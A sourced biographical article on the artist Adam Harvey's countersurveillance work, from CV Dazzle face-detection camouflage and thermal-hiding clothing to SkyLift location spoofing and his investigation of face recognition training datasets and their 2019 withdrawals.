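# Adam Harvey: career of an artist and researcher on computer vision and surveillance

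## From photography to camouflage against face detection

Adam Harvey is an American artist and technologist in Berlin who works on computer vision, software that extracts information from images or video. He is best known for CV Dazzle (2010), a series of hairstyles and makeup designs that kept a widely used program from finding the wearer's face in a photograph. His later projects include clothing and other products designed to counter surveillance, an investigation of the photo collections used to develop face recognition, and software that finds munitions in video from war zones.

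Harvey went to Pennsylvania State University to study mechanical engineering. In his second year he started work as a photojournalist on the student newspaper, The Daily Collegian, and he spent the next four years on digital media and photography, he said in Rhizome's *Artist Profile*, a 2012 interview. He graduated with a BA in Integrative Arts, according to *Adam Harvey*, a short biography from HfG Karlsruhe, the German art and design university where he later held a fellowship. The biography dates the degree to 2004, while Harvey's current website gives 2001. 2004 fits the interview better, because Harvey said he returned to university in 2008 after four years as a web designer and photographer. He also gave his age as 31, so he would have been about 20 in 2001.

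Harvey returned to school at New York University's Interactive Telecommunications Program (ITP), a two-year master's programme in the university's arts school where students build projects out of code, electronics and media. He studied computational photography, wearable technology and physical computing, which involves building devices that sense and respond to their surroundings. He graduated in 2010.

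By then he had turned from taking photographs to obstructing cameras. Harvey told Rhizome that the change was gradual and began with the Patriot Act, the 2001 law that widened the US government's surveillance powers, which he called "the beginning of the end of photography" as he knew it from art history books. In a much later interview, Harvey and Smith's *Counter(media) Intelligence and Visioning*, he described a "harsh realization" that photographs were also evidence. He dated the turn in his work to about 2009, when he saw that pictures posted online would make the Internet into a giant face recognition database. This recollection is consistent with an early interview, Armpriester (2011), *Adam Harvey and The Anti-Face*, in which he was already asking how to keep party photos away from search engines that could detect faces. In *Scramble Face Recognition Tech with CV Dazzle Camouflage*,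 the journalist Robinson Meyer (2014) recounts hearing Harvey give a more mundane explanation at Princeton. Facebook had begun to suggest whom to tag in photos, and a respectable adult might not want to be tagged in a picture from a nightclub.

### Finding a face and naming it

Face detection and face recognition are separate operations that often go by the same name. Detection finds any faces in an image and outputs a rectangle around each one. Recognition compares a detected face with others to identify the person. According to *Can we still avoid automatic face detection?* (Wilber, Shmatikov and Belongie, 2016), a typical system locates points such as the eyes and nose, warps the face towards a standard frontal view, and converts it into a list of numbers called a feature vector before comparing faces. Harvey writes on the *CV Dazzle* project's web page that these vectors usually contain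 512, 1,024 or 2,048 numbers and are usually compared by cosine similarity. For two vectors a and b, this is a·b / (|a||b|), which approaches 1 as their directions align.

Developers mostly train software to perform these steps instead of writing the rules by hand. The model learns from a collection of example photographs, called a training dataset. Developers then measure its performance on a benchmark dataset, which they keep apart from training. Harvey later researched where the photographs in these datasets came from.

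For CV Dazzle the order of the steps was what mattered. A system that never finds a face has nothing to recognise.

### The Viola-Jones detector and the "anti-face"

Paul Viola and Michael Jones introduced the first widely used face detector in 2001. Harvey recounts in *What Is a Face?* (2021), an essay for Meatspace Press, that it defined a frontal face within a greyscale square of 24 by 24 pixels. Inside the square, the program places adjoining rectangles, adds up the brightness in each, and takes the difference. The strip across the eyes, for example, is normally darker than the strip across the upper cheeks. To do this quickly, the program first computes a table called the integral image. Each entry holds the total brightness above and to the left of one point, so the program can find the sum over any rectangle by adding two entries and subtracting two others.

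The program makes these comparisons in about 20 to 25 stages. It slides a window over the picture at many sizes and rejects the window at each position as soon as it fails a stage. According to Harvey's text for DIS Magazine's *How to Hide from Machines*, the program typically reports a face only when two or three windows that passed every stage overlap. Someone can therefore stay hidden if nearly every window fails just one stage, which Harvey describes as appearing "one step below the threshold of detection".

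Harvey ran a genetic algorithm on the version of the detector in OpenCV, a free software library, to learn which features counted most. The algorithm repeatedly varied candidate images and kept those that scored best. The prototypical faces it produced relied heavily on dark areas around the eyes, left-right symmetry, a stable nose bridge and the shadow under the nose. To reverse these features, Harvey suggested putting light colours on dark skin and dark colours on light skin, letting hair fall across the nose bridge and one eye, and making the two halves of the face differ. He called the result an "anti-face". Ordinary eye make-up makes a face easier to detect because it deepens the shadows on which the detector depends.

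The name CV Dazzle combines the abbreviation for computer vision with dazzle, the First World War practice of painting warships in bold, cubist-looking shapes that hid a ship's size and heading but left it visible. In his text for the 2010 thesis show, Harvey described the makeup as "camouflage to computers and decoration to humans".

Look 1, styled by the hairdresser Pia Vivas, was part of Harvey's thesis, which Despina Papadopoulos advised. Looks 2 to 4 followed the same year with Lauren Boyle and Marco Roso of the online magazine DIS. The New York Times commissioned Look 5 and ran it in December 2013 in an illustrated opinion feature on facial recognition. Harvey (2010) presented *CV Dazzle* in July 2010 at The Next HOPE, a hacker conference. The project also won a student prize for speculative design, and Core77 interviewed him about the prize in its article *CV Dazzle*. The security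 writer Bruce Schneier's *Makeup to Fool Face Recognition Software* (2010) linked to the project in April 2010, and commenters pointed out the same day that the patterns defeated detection rather than recognition, and only one class of detector. Both points were correct, and Harvey repeated them to journalists for years.

### Harvey's results and other people's

Harvey reports testing Looks 1 to 5 against four detectors supplied with OpenCV, three for frontal faces and one for faces seen from the side. The looks blocked detection in all 20 combinations except Look 1 with the side-view detector. He includes the short program used for the test so that others can repeat it.

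This is good evidence for a narrow claim. Harvey says the pictures have roughly the light and pose of passport photographs, and a side-view detector should miss most pictures of that kind with or without makeup. The evidence therefore comes mainly from the frontal detectors, where the looks succeeded 15 times out of 15. The table doesn't include the same models with bare faces, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the styling. Harvey acknowledges the other limits: the test used still images in visible light, overhead lighting would shift the shadows and could change the outcome, and any other family of detector would need a different design.

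In the text for DIS Magazine he had gone further, stating without figures that the looks also worked against Facebook's PhotoTagger, Google's Picasa and a system called eblearn. By 2016, the makeup could fail against Facebook's software. Wilber and colleagues, three computer scientists at Cornell, mainly studied digital filters, uploading more than 19,000 altered pictures to test accounts, but they also tried a face in Dazzle-style makeup. Facebook detected it and asked the user to name the person. They conceded that the software sometimes missed such faces, but said that a few good detections are enough to start building a recognition model of someone. They gave no success rate for the makeup, so their result doesn't show how often it failed.

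Meyer wore the makeup in daily life around Washington for several days, and people stared throughout. The first application took 45 minutes. An iPhone camera draws a yellow box around the faces it detects, and by that test the makeup worked in three attempts out of five, but never when Meyer had a beard.

Phones became the usual way to test whether the makeup worked. In 2020 a makeup artist needed five tries and press-on gems to defeat Apple's Face ID, according to Digital Trends' *‘Dazzle’ makeup won’t trick facial recognition. Here’s what experts say will*, while a writer for Vice (2020) found that an iPhone would not unlock for a face in Dazzle makeup. Harvey argues in an archived copy of the project's site, *Computer Vision Dazzle Camouflage* (2020), that testing a look on a phone settles nothing, because the tester has to know which algorithm the look is being tested against. Another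 problem is that Face ID compares the face with the owner's, and reportedly uses depth as well, so a phone may stay locked only because it detected a face that didn't match closely enough.

### Obsolescence and the looks of 2020

Harvey estimates that security systems dropped the Viola-Jones detector between 2013 and 2016. Its successors are convolutional neural networks, which learn visual features from large datasets instead of comparing simple rectangles. He says that since 2016 his site has advised against using Looks 1 to 5.

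During the 2020 protests over the killing of George Floyd, people shared Dazzle makeup tips on social media as a defence against police face recognition. Harvey tweeted, "You can just wear a mask now." He told Digital Trends that the algorithm behind the original designs was no longer in use, but that the method of reverse-engineering an algorithm and then designing against it could still apply to modern systems.

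When people say CV Dazzle no longer works, Harvey has consistently replied that it is a strategy, not a pattern, and that the proper question is whether "design X" works against "algorithm Y". This is a fair defence of the old photographs, since he had tied them to one detector. But it also makes the general idea very hard to refute, because any look that fails can count as the wrong look for that algorithm. A design that beats a current detector under stated conditions would support the idea.

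In September 2020, Harvey offered two candidates, Looks 6 and 7, which he designed in 3D for the exhibition *Designs for Different Futures*. The Walker Art Center in Minneapolis organised the exhibition with museums in Philadelphia and Chicago, as Arte al Día (2020) reported in *Walker Art Center Exhibits “Designs for Different Futures”*. Neural networks depend on the geometric relations between parts of the face, which the new looks are meant to disturb. Harvey's table of results ends at Look 5 and does not cover them.

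Other researchers have shown that makeup can still work against face recognition, though with difficulty. Communications of the ACM describes an experiment at Ben-Gurion University in Israel in which a two-camera system identified a person without makeup in 47.57% of frames, with random makeup in 33.73%, and with makeup planned by an attack algorithm in 1.22%. That makeup looked natural and targeted recognition rather than detection, so the technique differs from Harvey's. In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* (2026), Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues mocked up 50 disguises without an algorithm's guidance and tried them on themselves against open-source recognition software. Nineteen succeeded. Most of the makeup designs failed, but one, a geometric pattern, succeeded. All the successful disguises hid the eyes and the nose bridge, the region Harvey had singled out in 2010 for a much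 simpler detector. Neither team tested Harvey's own looks.

Harvey told Communications of the ACM that he was no longer actively maintaining or developing CV Dazzle, but his homepage still marks it as ongoing. The homepage also lists it in *Camouflage: Designed to Deceive*, an exhibition at the International Spy Museum in Washington. The exhibition opened on March 1, 2026, according to the museum's announcement, *Spy Museum Debuts New Special Exhibit* (2026). Neither the announcement nor the museum's exhibition page, *Camouflage*, mentions CV Dazzle.

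Harvey's biography calls CV Dazzle "the first documented camouflage technique" to defeat a computer vision algorithm. Seven years earlier, *Engineering Privacy in Public* (Alexander and Smith, 2003) had already addressed how to confound face recognition. Their conference slides list "defeating face recognition" as their first experiment and include a slide show of disguises. A disguise may not count as camouflage, but the claim would be safer if Harvey limited it to hair and makeup designed against face detection.

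### Critics of the idea

One objection applies even to looks that work, which is that they make the wearer conspicuous. Wilber and colleagues note that people remember distinctive faces more easily, which defeats the purpose wherever a human is watching. *Novel AI Camera Camouflage* (2024) proposes subtler cosmetic changes partly for this reason. Harvey had accepted this drawback from the start, since he wanted the wearer to be visible to people but not to machines.

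Publishing a look also helps developers of face detection, who can add pictures of it to their training data, as the computer scientist John Magee told Communications of the ACM. Harvey told Armpriester in 2011 that this was "a big dilemma", and by 2020 he was using his site to ask people not to post their looks on Instagram or Facebook.

The most serious criticism of CV Dazzle is political. Torin Monahan, who studies surveillance, argues in the National Communication Association's *Resisting Surveillance Through Art* (2015) that the project treats surveillance as inevitable and leaves each person to adapt to it, as prey animals do. He says this hides the fact that surveillance affects people unequally. In his view, pictures of "privileged white bodies" in tribal-looking face paint make a game of being unreadable, while real systems mark people of colour as threatening. He would rather see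 artists expose institutions and prompt collective action.

Harvey answers that calling personal resistance too individualistic discourages people from probing opaque systems, that collective action can grow out of such experiments, and that countering mass surveillance requires legal tools as well as technical ones. This answers the charge of individualism reasonably well, because people who wear the makeup can also campaign for laws. It does not address Monahan's point about race, which concerned who gets watched. On the archived 2020 site, Harvey suggests that CV Dazzle probably works better on dark skin because many systems learned from too few dark-skinned faces, but this only concerns whether the camouflage works.

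## Countersurveillance products and the move to Berlin

After CV Dazzle, Harvey looked for ways to interfere with other signals people give off, such as body heat and phone radio traffic. He had already made CamoFlash, a clutch bag that shone powerful LEDs at paparazzi to overexpose their pictures. Harvey writes that it works within ten feet. It remained a prototype, but several of the later objects went on sale.

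### Clothing against thermal cameras

Stealth Wear (2013) is a small collection of garments meant to hide the wearer from thermal cameras on drones. These cameras detect the long-wave infrared radiation that warm bodies give off, so people stand out from cooler surroundings. Harvey explains in *Stealth Wear* that the garments' silver-plated fabric reflects and diffuses this radiation, so less of it reaches the camera. He told the blog Disco Droppings in 2013 that the outside also reflects the temperature of nearby objects. He admitted that masking body heat completely is very difficult, because the heat has to go somewhere. The garments instead produce a heat pattern that doesn't look human, which he expected to work best against software that detects people automatically.

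Harvey developed the collection in autumn 2012 after an invitation to exhibit with the London fashion retailer Primitive. He had planned to show new CV Dazzle designs, but Primitive's owners liked his prototype of a hoodie. Johanna Bloomfield, a fashion designer with a background in menswear and sports clothing, designed the finished hoodie, and she and Harvey designed a burqa. The third piece was a hijab. Harvey took the idea from traditional Islamic dress, replacing a garment that separates man and God with one that separates man and drone. Smithsonian Magazine's *Drone Couture* links the choice to drone strikes, most of which took place in mainly Muslim countries at the time. Harvey told Disco Droppings that he had struggled with making a burqa because he felt it would reinforce an oppressive garment.

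The collection opened on January 17, 2013 at the London offices of Tank magazine. Primitive sold several pieces, including one burqa, and Harvey later sold others himself. In 2018, he and the clothing company Acronym made an anti-drone parka on commission for the German Spy Museum in Berlin.

The evidence that the fabric works comes from demonstrations. Harvey publishes pictures he took with a thermal camera, some of them with a handheld one in New York. According to AND Festival's *Stealth Wear / Adam Harvey*, visitors to that festival tried on the hoodie and watched their own thermal image live on a screen. These demonstrations reasonably support the claim that the fabric hides heat, but neither account describes a test from the air, and a hoodie leaves the legs exposed. The philosopher Grégoire Chamayou writes in *Drone Theory* that the fabric makes the body "practically invisible" to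 drones' thermal cameras, a much stronger claim than Harvey's own.

In his current biography, though, Harvey says that he introduced "a new and functional form of thermal camouflage" that is now widely used in military contexts. He names no army, manufacturer or product. The only sign of military interest on his Stealth Wear page is a tweet from the US Air Force's general counsel. He also notes on that page that an ordinary emergency blanket reflects heat in the same way, so the principle was not new in 2012. Widespread military use of heat-reflecting clothing would not show that its makers got the idea from Harvey.

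### A case that cuts off a phone

OFF Pocket (2013), which Harvey also made with Bloomfield, is a phone case that works as a Faraday cage, an enclosure of conducting material that radio waves cannot easily cross. According to Harvey, in *OFF Pocket*, it blocks frequencies from 700 megahertz to 5 gigahertz, which covers mobile networks, Wi-Fi and GPS. Turning the phone off may not have the same effect. Popular Science's *Hide From GPS With This Signal-Blocking Phone Case* (2013) cites Seth Schoen, a technologist at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, who warned that a phone that looks off may not be fully off.

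Harvey and Bloomfield asked for $35,000 on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and raised $56,447, according to *Support for anti-tracking wear on the rise*, a news item from the International Association of Privacy Professionals. The campaign ran in August 2013, two months after Edward Snowden's first disclosures about US mass surveillance.

OFF Pocket was the closest Harvey came to an ordinary consumer product. ArtReview's *2014 FutureGreats Adam Harvey* (2014), written by a critic who owned one, called it "a working product that anyone can buy". The critic's remark was not a measurement, but the physics is well established, and an owner can do a simple check by calling a phone inside the case. Harvey eventually stopped making the case because production cost too much. The Victoria and Albert Museum in London has one in its collection.

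### The Privacy Gift Shop

In 2013 a US intelligence agency asked Harvey for permission to reproduce pictures of his work in a classified document. *The Privacy Gift Shop*, Gabrielson's 2016 article for the IAPP, identifies the agency as the National Security Agency. Harvey agreed. He told Gabrielson that he found the request funny but also worrying, and that it strengthened his wish to teach a wider public about surveillance. He wanted people to be able to discuss the subject without anxiety, and he thought gift shops were friendlier than art museums.

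Lauren Cornell of the New Museum, a contemporary art museum in New York, encouraged the idea. The Privacy Gift Shop opened inside the museum's store and ran from August 28 to September 22, according to Untapped Cities. It sold OFF Pockets, anti-drone scarves, a metal dollar bill that shields the cards in a wallet from radio scanners, and an "I Love NY" T-shirt with lettering meant to defeat text-reading software. Harvey later took the shop to Tel Aviv, London and Vienna and ran a version online.

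Harvey welcomed journalists calling his works products, because he thought people approach a product with less apprehension than art. His formula was "20 percent education and 80 percent provocative". By that standard, an object could succeed without selling or even working especially well, as long as it provoked discussion. Gabrielson writes that the projects don't really stop surveillance, and that Harvey saw each as a challenge to it.

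Some people objected that such goods help criminals. Harvey called this thinking "tainted and outdated" and answered that criminals also use phones and cars. The comparison is rather loose, because an anti-drone hoodie has far fewer other uses than a car.

In a 2017 interview recorded in *Dressing for a machine-readable world* (Cerella, 2019), Antonio Cerella asked whether Harvey's work left people with nothing to do but hide as individuals, which is close to Monahan's criticism of CV Dazzle. Harvey agreed that nobody can stop surveillance altogether or opt out of it completely, but said people can still block or reduce some kinds. He compared an anti-thermal garment to a tuxedo, which is worth owning even if you wear it only once or twice a year. He also disliked the word "resistance", because resisting means giving something up and he wanted to give people new opportunities. But by his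 own account silver-plated fabric is expensive, and production costs had ended OFF Pocket.

### Think Privacy, from New York to Luxembourg

The shop's poster series, Think Privacy, lasted longer than its gadgets. It imitates the motivational posters in Facebook's offices but replaces their messages with warnings such as "Data Never Dies" and "Metadata Kills". It started with four posters and a large mirror for visitors' selfies, with the words "Today's Selfie Is Tomorrow's Biometric Profile" on it. Harvey (2016), in *Think Privacy*, dates this launch to March 2013, but he also describes it as part of the New Museum shop, which opened that August.

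Museums then commissioned new versions. For the film-maker Laura Poitras's 2016 exhibition *Astro Noise* at the Whitney Museum in New York, Harvey made a postcard to tell visitors that their attendance "has been permanently recorded". He made versions for the Victoria and Albert Museum and the Aksioma gallery in Ljubljana in 2017, and one for the Seoul Mediacity Biennale in 2018.

The largest commission came in 2026 from Elektron, an arts organisation in Luxembourg, thirteen years after Harvey had started the series as a parody of corporate messaging. From July 14 to October 31, Elektron ran the posters as a nationwide advertising campaign, with translations into Luxembourgish, German, French and Portuguese. One of the new designs gives "The Tracking Pixel" as the answer to what the most popular image in the world is. A tracking pixel is a tiny, usually invisible image that lets a sender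 or website detect when someone has loaded it. Elektron also held an exhibition with a mirror installation at its space in Esch-sur-Alzette from July 22 to October 3. Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, invited the public to see the exhibition and described the posters as a public information campaign in CNPD's *Think Privacy*.

### Teaching, NEW INC and the move

In New York, Harvey taught a course called "Stratosphere of Surveillance" as an adjunct professor at NYU. In 2014 he joined the first class of NEW INC, the New Museum's incubator, which gives people in art, design and technology workspace and support for new ventures. BroadwayWorld's *NEW INC Sets Advisory Council First Wave of Members* (2014) lists him among the first 24 full-time members, with "countersurveillance products" as his field.

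Harvey moved to Berlin in the first half of 2016. Gabrielson wrote that year that Harvey would soon move there. His profile for re:publica 2016, a Berlin conference on digital society, already describes him as based in the city, and in a June interview with Computer Vision News (2016) he used the phrase "here in Germany". The introduction to another interview, Perspective Daily's *Die Privatsphäre kommt nicht über Nacht zurück*, says he had moved from New York five months earlier but gives no reason.

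Harvey told Computer Vision News that companies such as Google and Facebook, whose business depends on surveillance, have a worse reputation in Germany, "where people care about that", than in the United States. In 2017 he called the lack of US regulation on data collection "astonishingly punitive" towards consumers. He did not give these views as his reason for leaving the United States, though they would be consistent with that decision.

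### False faces on a scarf

Harvey returned to face detection with HyperFace (2017), a textile pattern full of shapes that a detector would take for faces. CV Dazzle had used the opposite method, making the real face harder to find. HyperFace exploits programs that keep only the largest or highest-scoring face in a picture. If a printed face scores higher than the wearer's, such a program may ignore the wearer.

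Harvey presented the idea in December 2016 at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Hamburg. It appeared as a textile print the next month at the Sundance Film Festival, in *NeuroSpeculative AfroFeminism*, a project by the design collective Hyphen-Labs about the roles of black women in technology and culture.

An early prototype made a detector register more than 1,200 possible faces, according to The Creators Project's *Countersurveillance textiles trick computer vision software*. A count like this depends heavily on the detector's settings. For the comparison in *HyperFace*, Harvey set the program to look for faces as small as 24 pixels and marked possible faces without the usual requirement of overlapping detections. Some of the printed shapes also passed as true faces. The pattern could therefore produce false detections, but all the results are Harvey's own. The method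 would also do little against a system that keeps every face it finds, since the wearer's face would be among them.

Harvey says that he designed and tested the published patterns only for the Viola-Jones detector, which was already old. In May 2017 he still planned to sell HyperFace garments that autumn, but he never did. He now explains that the pattern's value as camouflage was temporary and has passed. HyperFace remained a prototype, and the Vitra Design Museum exhibited the textile in 2018.

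### Building face recognition for artists

By this time Harvey was also building the kind of systems he had been trying to obstruct. In 2016 he was developing a computer vision toolkit for Trevor Paglen, an artist known for work on surveillance and machine vision. In 2017 he built the face recognition for *Hansel & Gretel*, an installation about surveillance created by the artist Ai Weiwei and the architects Jacques Herzog and Pierre de Meuron. It ran at the Park Avenue Armory in New York from June 7 to August 6 that year.

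Visitors first walked through a dark hall while infrared cameras in the ceiling photographed them and drones flew overhead. Projectors traced their paths on the floor. In a second set of rooms, they could take a selfie at a computer, and Harvey's software searched the stored pictures for the same person. twi-ny's *Jacques Herzog, Pierre de Meuron, Ai Weiwei* (2017) credits Harvey with the technology and says visitors would probably be happy to see their faces added to the wall. The software often failed. Architectural Record's *All seeing if not all knowing* reports that, at the press preview, the architects' estimates of its success rate rose from 40 to 50 and then 60 percent.

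Harvey explained his change of direction to Cerella later in 2017, when he was in London to open MegaPixels, an installation about face recognition datasets. He said he had approached computer vision as something to avoid, but this now limited his ability to communicate. He had decided to embrace the technology because it was here to stay, and was considering how human rights groups could use it. This was a change from the position behind CV Dazzle, although he presented it as a way to keep protesting surveillance.

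### SkyLift and the 2017 residency

SkyLift is a small transmitter that makes a phone report the wrong location. Phones estimate their position partly from nearby Wi-Fi routers, each of which broadcasts an identifying number. Companies such as Google and Apple match these numbers to places. SkyLift broadcasts numbers recorded somewhere else, so the phone reports that location instead.

Harvey made SkyLift for an exhibition in Nantes, France, in which the art collective !Mediengruppe Bitnik recreated the room where the WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange was living in London's Ecuadorian embassy. Surya Mattu did the initial research and worked on the proof of concept, as Mattu writes in *Skylift*. The collective and Harvey recorded 60 Wi-Fi networks around the embassy, and SkyLift rebroadcast them in the gallery so that visitors' phones showed their location as London. A biography for the Elevate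 festival dates the device to 2015, but Harvey has said that he and Mattu created the first version in summer 2016, and Vice covered it as a new project that year.

The Vice reporter was unsure whether the trick would work with the game Pokémon Go, which also uses GPS. An update to the article reported that it did: "We just caught a pidgey." Harvey supplied the photographs, so this was not a fully independent test. But Srdjan Capkun of ETH Zurich had independently demonstrated the weakness in 2008, and the artists Bengt Sjölén and Gordan Savicic had used it in 2012 for their project Packetbridge, which Vice describes as the basis of SkyLift.

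In 2017 Harvey developed SkyLift further in a web residency from Akademie Schloss Solitude in Stuttgart and ZKM, a centre for art and media in Karlsruhe. Tatiana Bazzichelli curated the round on the theme of whistleblowing and evidence. In his proposal, *SkyLift* (Harvey, 2017), he wrote that he wanted to help activists get around location restrictions on services and obscure the location data attached to their files. The new version cut the cost from about $50 to $5 and the setup time from several hours to about 15 minutes. He published the code and said in an interview, *The Future of Living With Surveillance* (Herrmann, 2017), that the device still performed poorly where many routers were active. In 2018 he reused SkyLift for *Data Pools*, a work made with Anastasia Kubrak that made people's phones appear to be at the homes of Silicon Valley's elite.

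Herrmann also asked Harvey whether he was an activist. Harvey said he was not, because others did far more for democracy. He next planned an interactive book on what low-resolution images can reveal.

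## Investigating face datasets with Jules LaPlace

With CV Dazzle and HyperFace, Harvey had tried to stop software from finding the wearer's face. In 2017 he began asking whose faces were used to train such software and whether those people knew. His new project, MegaPixels, started as a kiosk at the Glass Room, a London exhibition presented by Mozilla and curated by the digital rights group Tactical Tech.

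The kiosk searched MegaFace, a large dataset of faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Its software converted the visitor's face into a feature vector of 128 numbers, compared it with vectors computed in advance for MegaFace, and displayed the five closest matches with their scores. Visitors could print a summary. Harvey writes in *MegaPixels* that the computer stored none of their data and that two of about 15,000 users reported finding themselves in the dataset.

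That rate is a poor guide to how many people MegaFace covers, because visitors to a London exhibition are not a sample of the people in Flickr photos and the software could easily miss someone. Harvey says the software is 99.38% accurate on a benchmark of frontal portraits, but warns that bad light, blur or an awkward angle can reduce the accuracy of face recognition to below 70%.

Harvey alone is credited with designing and developing the kiosk. According to the project description in The Living Library's *MegaPixels*, the Elevate festival in Austria commissioned an extension of the project to pedestrian datasets in 2018, and a website followed in April 2019. By then Harvey was working with Jules LaPlace, an artist and programmer who also contributed to VFRAME, Harvey's munitions-detection software. The programme entry for a 2019 talk, Harvey's *MegaPixels* (2019), and the credit line in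 Ars Electronica's *MegaPixels* both list the two as developers.

The credits for the successor site, Exposing.ai, are less consistent. Its *About* page names Harvey as the creator, and its requested citation lists only him, while AI Forensics' *Exposing.ai* describes Harvey and LaPlace as running it together. The websites are best treated as joint work, although none of these credits separates LaPlace's programming from the research.

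### Following a dataset through its citations

For each dataset, the project reviewed the images, stated purpose and funding sources. It then looked for the dataset's users. Researchers who release a dataset normally publish a paper about it, and others who use the data cite that paper.

Harvey (2021), in *Origins and Endpoints*, describes checking the citing papers by hand, hundreds or thousands of them for each dataset. A paper counted only if its authors would have needed to download the images. It did not count if it mentioned the dataset in passing or used a model that someone else had already trained. The project then mapped the remaining papers by their authors' stated institutions. By April 2019 Harvey had collected more than 300 face datasets and identified some 5,000 papers citing them, according to the Financial Times' *Who’s using your face?*

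The manual check makes this much better evidence than a raw citation count. But the check misses companies and agencies that publish nothing, so the totals are minimums. A paper from a military university is evidence only of research, and the images may never have contributed to a working surveillance system. Harvey calls the maps a proxy for global trends, which seems right.

### MegaFace in numbers

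Researchers at the University of Washington built MegaFace from a collection of about 100 million photos and videos that Yahoo, then Flickr's owner, released in 2014. All of them carried Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work on stated conditions.

The project's *MegaFace* page lists 3,311,471 photos from 48,383 Flickr accounts. Some photos show several people, so the dataset contains 4,753,320 faces, grouped into 672,057 identities, or about seven faces each. Harvey's page on the kiosk instead gives 4.2 million photos. Biometric Update's lecture report, *Datasets driving facial recognition development fueled by data privacy violations*, mistakenly gives 672,000 as the number of faces rather than identities.

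Harvey found that 69% of the photos had licences prohibiting commercial use. All of them required credit to the photographer, which MegaFace did not give, although it included a web address for each image. Harvey calculates that each commercial use would amount to 3,311,471 licence violations if anyone enforced the terms, though he concedes that it is unclear what counts as commercial use of training data. MegaFace's makers did have buyers in mind, since they ask in their paper how someone who wants the best algorithm would know which to "implement or buy".

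Kashmir Hill, a reporter at The New York Times, obtained records of who had asked for the dataset. The requesters include Europol, the Turkish police, the defence contractor Northrop Grumman and Hoan Ton-That, the head of the face recognition company Clearview AI. Harvey writes in *Origins and Endpoints* that the records revealed use by several of these, but the MegaFace page more carefully describes download requests, since the records do not show what anyone did with the files.

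Hill and Aaron Krolik also found people who were in the pictures. KIM, a research group on AI at HfG Karlsruhe, excerpts their October 2019 article, in which a college student whose mother had posted family photos on Flickr said the researchers should have asked first. The family lived in Illinois, where a 2008 law penalises the use of residents' face scans without consent. Several lawyers told the reporters that companies using MegaFace might therefore face large claims.

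### The 2019 withdrawals

Microsoft released the largest of the other datasets, MS-Celeb-1M, in 2016. It held about 10 million images of nearly 100,000 people. Microsoft also distributed a list of one million names, most of them without pictures, so that researchers could collect more images. The company called these people celebrities, but Harvey's page on *MS-Celeb-1M (MS1M)* reports 798 journalists among those pictured. The dataset also included 107 images of Bruce Schneier, 104 of Laura Poitras and 220 of Ai Weiwei. Trevor Paglen's name was on the list, but the dataset had no images of him.

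Three smaller datasets came from cameras pointed at people going about their day:

- *Brainwash Dataset* describes 11,917 webcam images of customers in a San Francisco café, which a Stanford researcher used to train software to detect heads.
- Duke MTMC contains video of about 2,000 people walking across Duke University's campus, for research on tracking people from one camera to the next.
- *UnConstrained College Students Dataset* covers more than 1,700 people whom researchers in Colorado photographed through a telephoto lens from an office window, with money from US defence and intelligence agencies.

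Only the Colorado dataset was made for face recognition. Carlo Tomasi, one of the researchers behind Duke MTMC, insisted that he had never worked on face recognition in *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019), a letter to the student newspaper, The Duke Chronicle. This is a fair correction to some of the press coverage. But Harvey judged datasets by their later uses, and other researchers put the Duke images into a dataset for recognising low-resolution faces, according to the project's page on the *Duke Multi-Target Multi-Camera Tracking Dataset*.

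In April 2019 the Financial Times ran a long article by Madhumita Murgia, who had worked with Harvey. It introduced the subject through Jillian York, a digital rights activist and friend of Harvey's, whose photos he had found in a US government dataset. By early June Microsoft's dataset and the three smaller ones were all offline. KIM later wrote that Harvey's research had "forced" Microsoft, Duke and Stanford to delete their data. The institutions' explanations support this claim to very different degrees.

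A Duke vice president told The Duke Chronicle that media reports had led the university's ethics board to investigate (*A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces*, 2019). The board had approved recording in a defined indoor space, with access to the data on request. The researchers had filmed outdoors and put the data on a public website, which Duke took down on April 25. Tomasi apologised and took full responsibility. He said posters had told passers-by how to have their data erased, but nobody had asked. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of research on datasets, also credits the Financial Times and Harvey and LaPlace with prompting the removal, but dates it to June 2.

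Microsoft gave more ordinary reasons, telling the Financial Times that the research challenge was over and that the employee who had run the site had since left, according to the newspaper's story in The Irish Times, *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*. That could explain why Microsoft no longer needed the site, but not why it removed the site only days after the newspaper's report, so the publicity probably mattered.

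Stanford's catalogue entry for Stewart's *Brainwash dataset* (2015) states only that the depositor asked for its removal. In The Stanford Daily's *As facial recognition draws scrutiny nationwide, Stanford research raises questions* (2020), the university defended the collection of the images, saying that they came from a public webcam and did not require informed consent. On his page, Harvey attributes the removal to his report on Chinese military researchers' use of the images. The timing fits his account, but the authors declined to comment, so their motive is unknown.

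In Colorado the project did cause the withdrawal, though not by raising privacy concerns. Terrance Boult, who led the work there, complained in a mailing-list message, *Low And Very Low Resolution Face Image Datasets* (2020), that MegaPixels had illegally released metadata and made it too easy to cheat in the team's competition. Harvey had published the times when the photos were taken. Students tend to pass the same spot at the same hour each week, so the times probably helped competitors guess which pictures showed the same person. Boult thought the privacy complaints were misplaced. He said, according to Biometric Update's *UCCS facial recognition dataset creator says research succeeded and privacy concerns misplaced*, that the data was available only under a restricted licence and that the government had never received it.

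It is reasonable to say that Harvey and LaPlace's research, and the reporting based on it, prompted Duke to withdraw its dataset and probably prompted Microsoft to do the same. "Forced" is too strong, because the two had no power to compel anyone and only Duke acknowledged that press reports had led to its decision.

### Copies that stayed in use

Harvey did not think the withdrawals had solved the problem. "You can't make a data set disappear," he told the Financial Times that June, because people who have downloaded it can keep sharing it. Microsoft's images soon reappeared on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for research data.

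Often the images also remain available under another name. Researchers crop or relabel part of a dataset and release the result as a new one, which stays online when the original is taken down. In *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, Princeton researchers Peng, Mathur and Narayanan found at least 135 papers that used Duke's data and appeared after the takedown. At least 116 of them used derived datasets. The team's full study in 2021, as *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) recounts, found that Duke's and Microsoft's datasets were still widely available through file-sharing sites and derived datasets, and that papers published months after the withdrawals had used them hundreds of times.

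By contrast, *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four projects on the code-sharing site GitHub still using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with 21 in an earlier study. But the 2023 search used the dataset's name, so it would miss many projects that use a renamed version.

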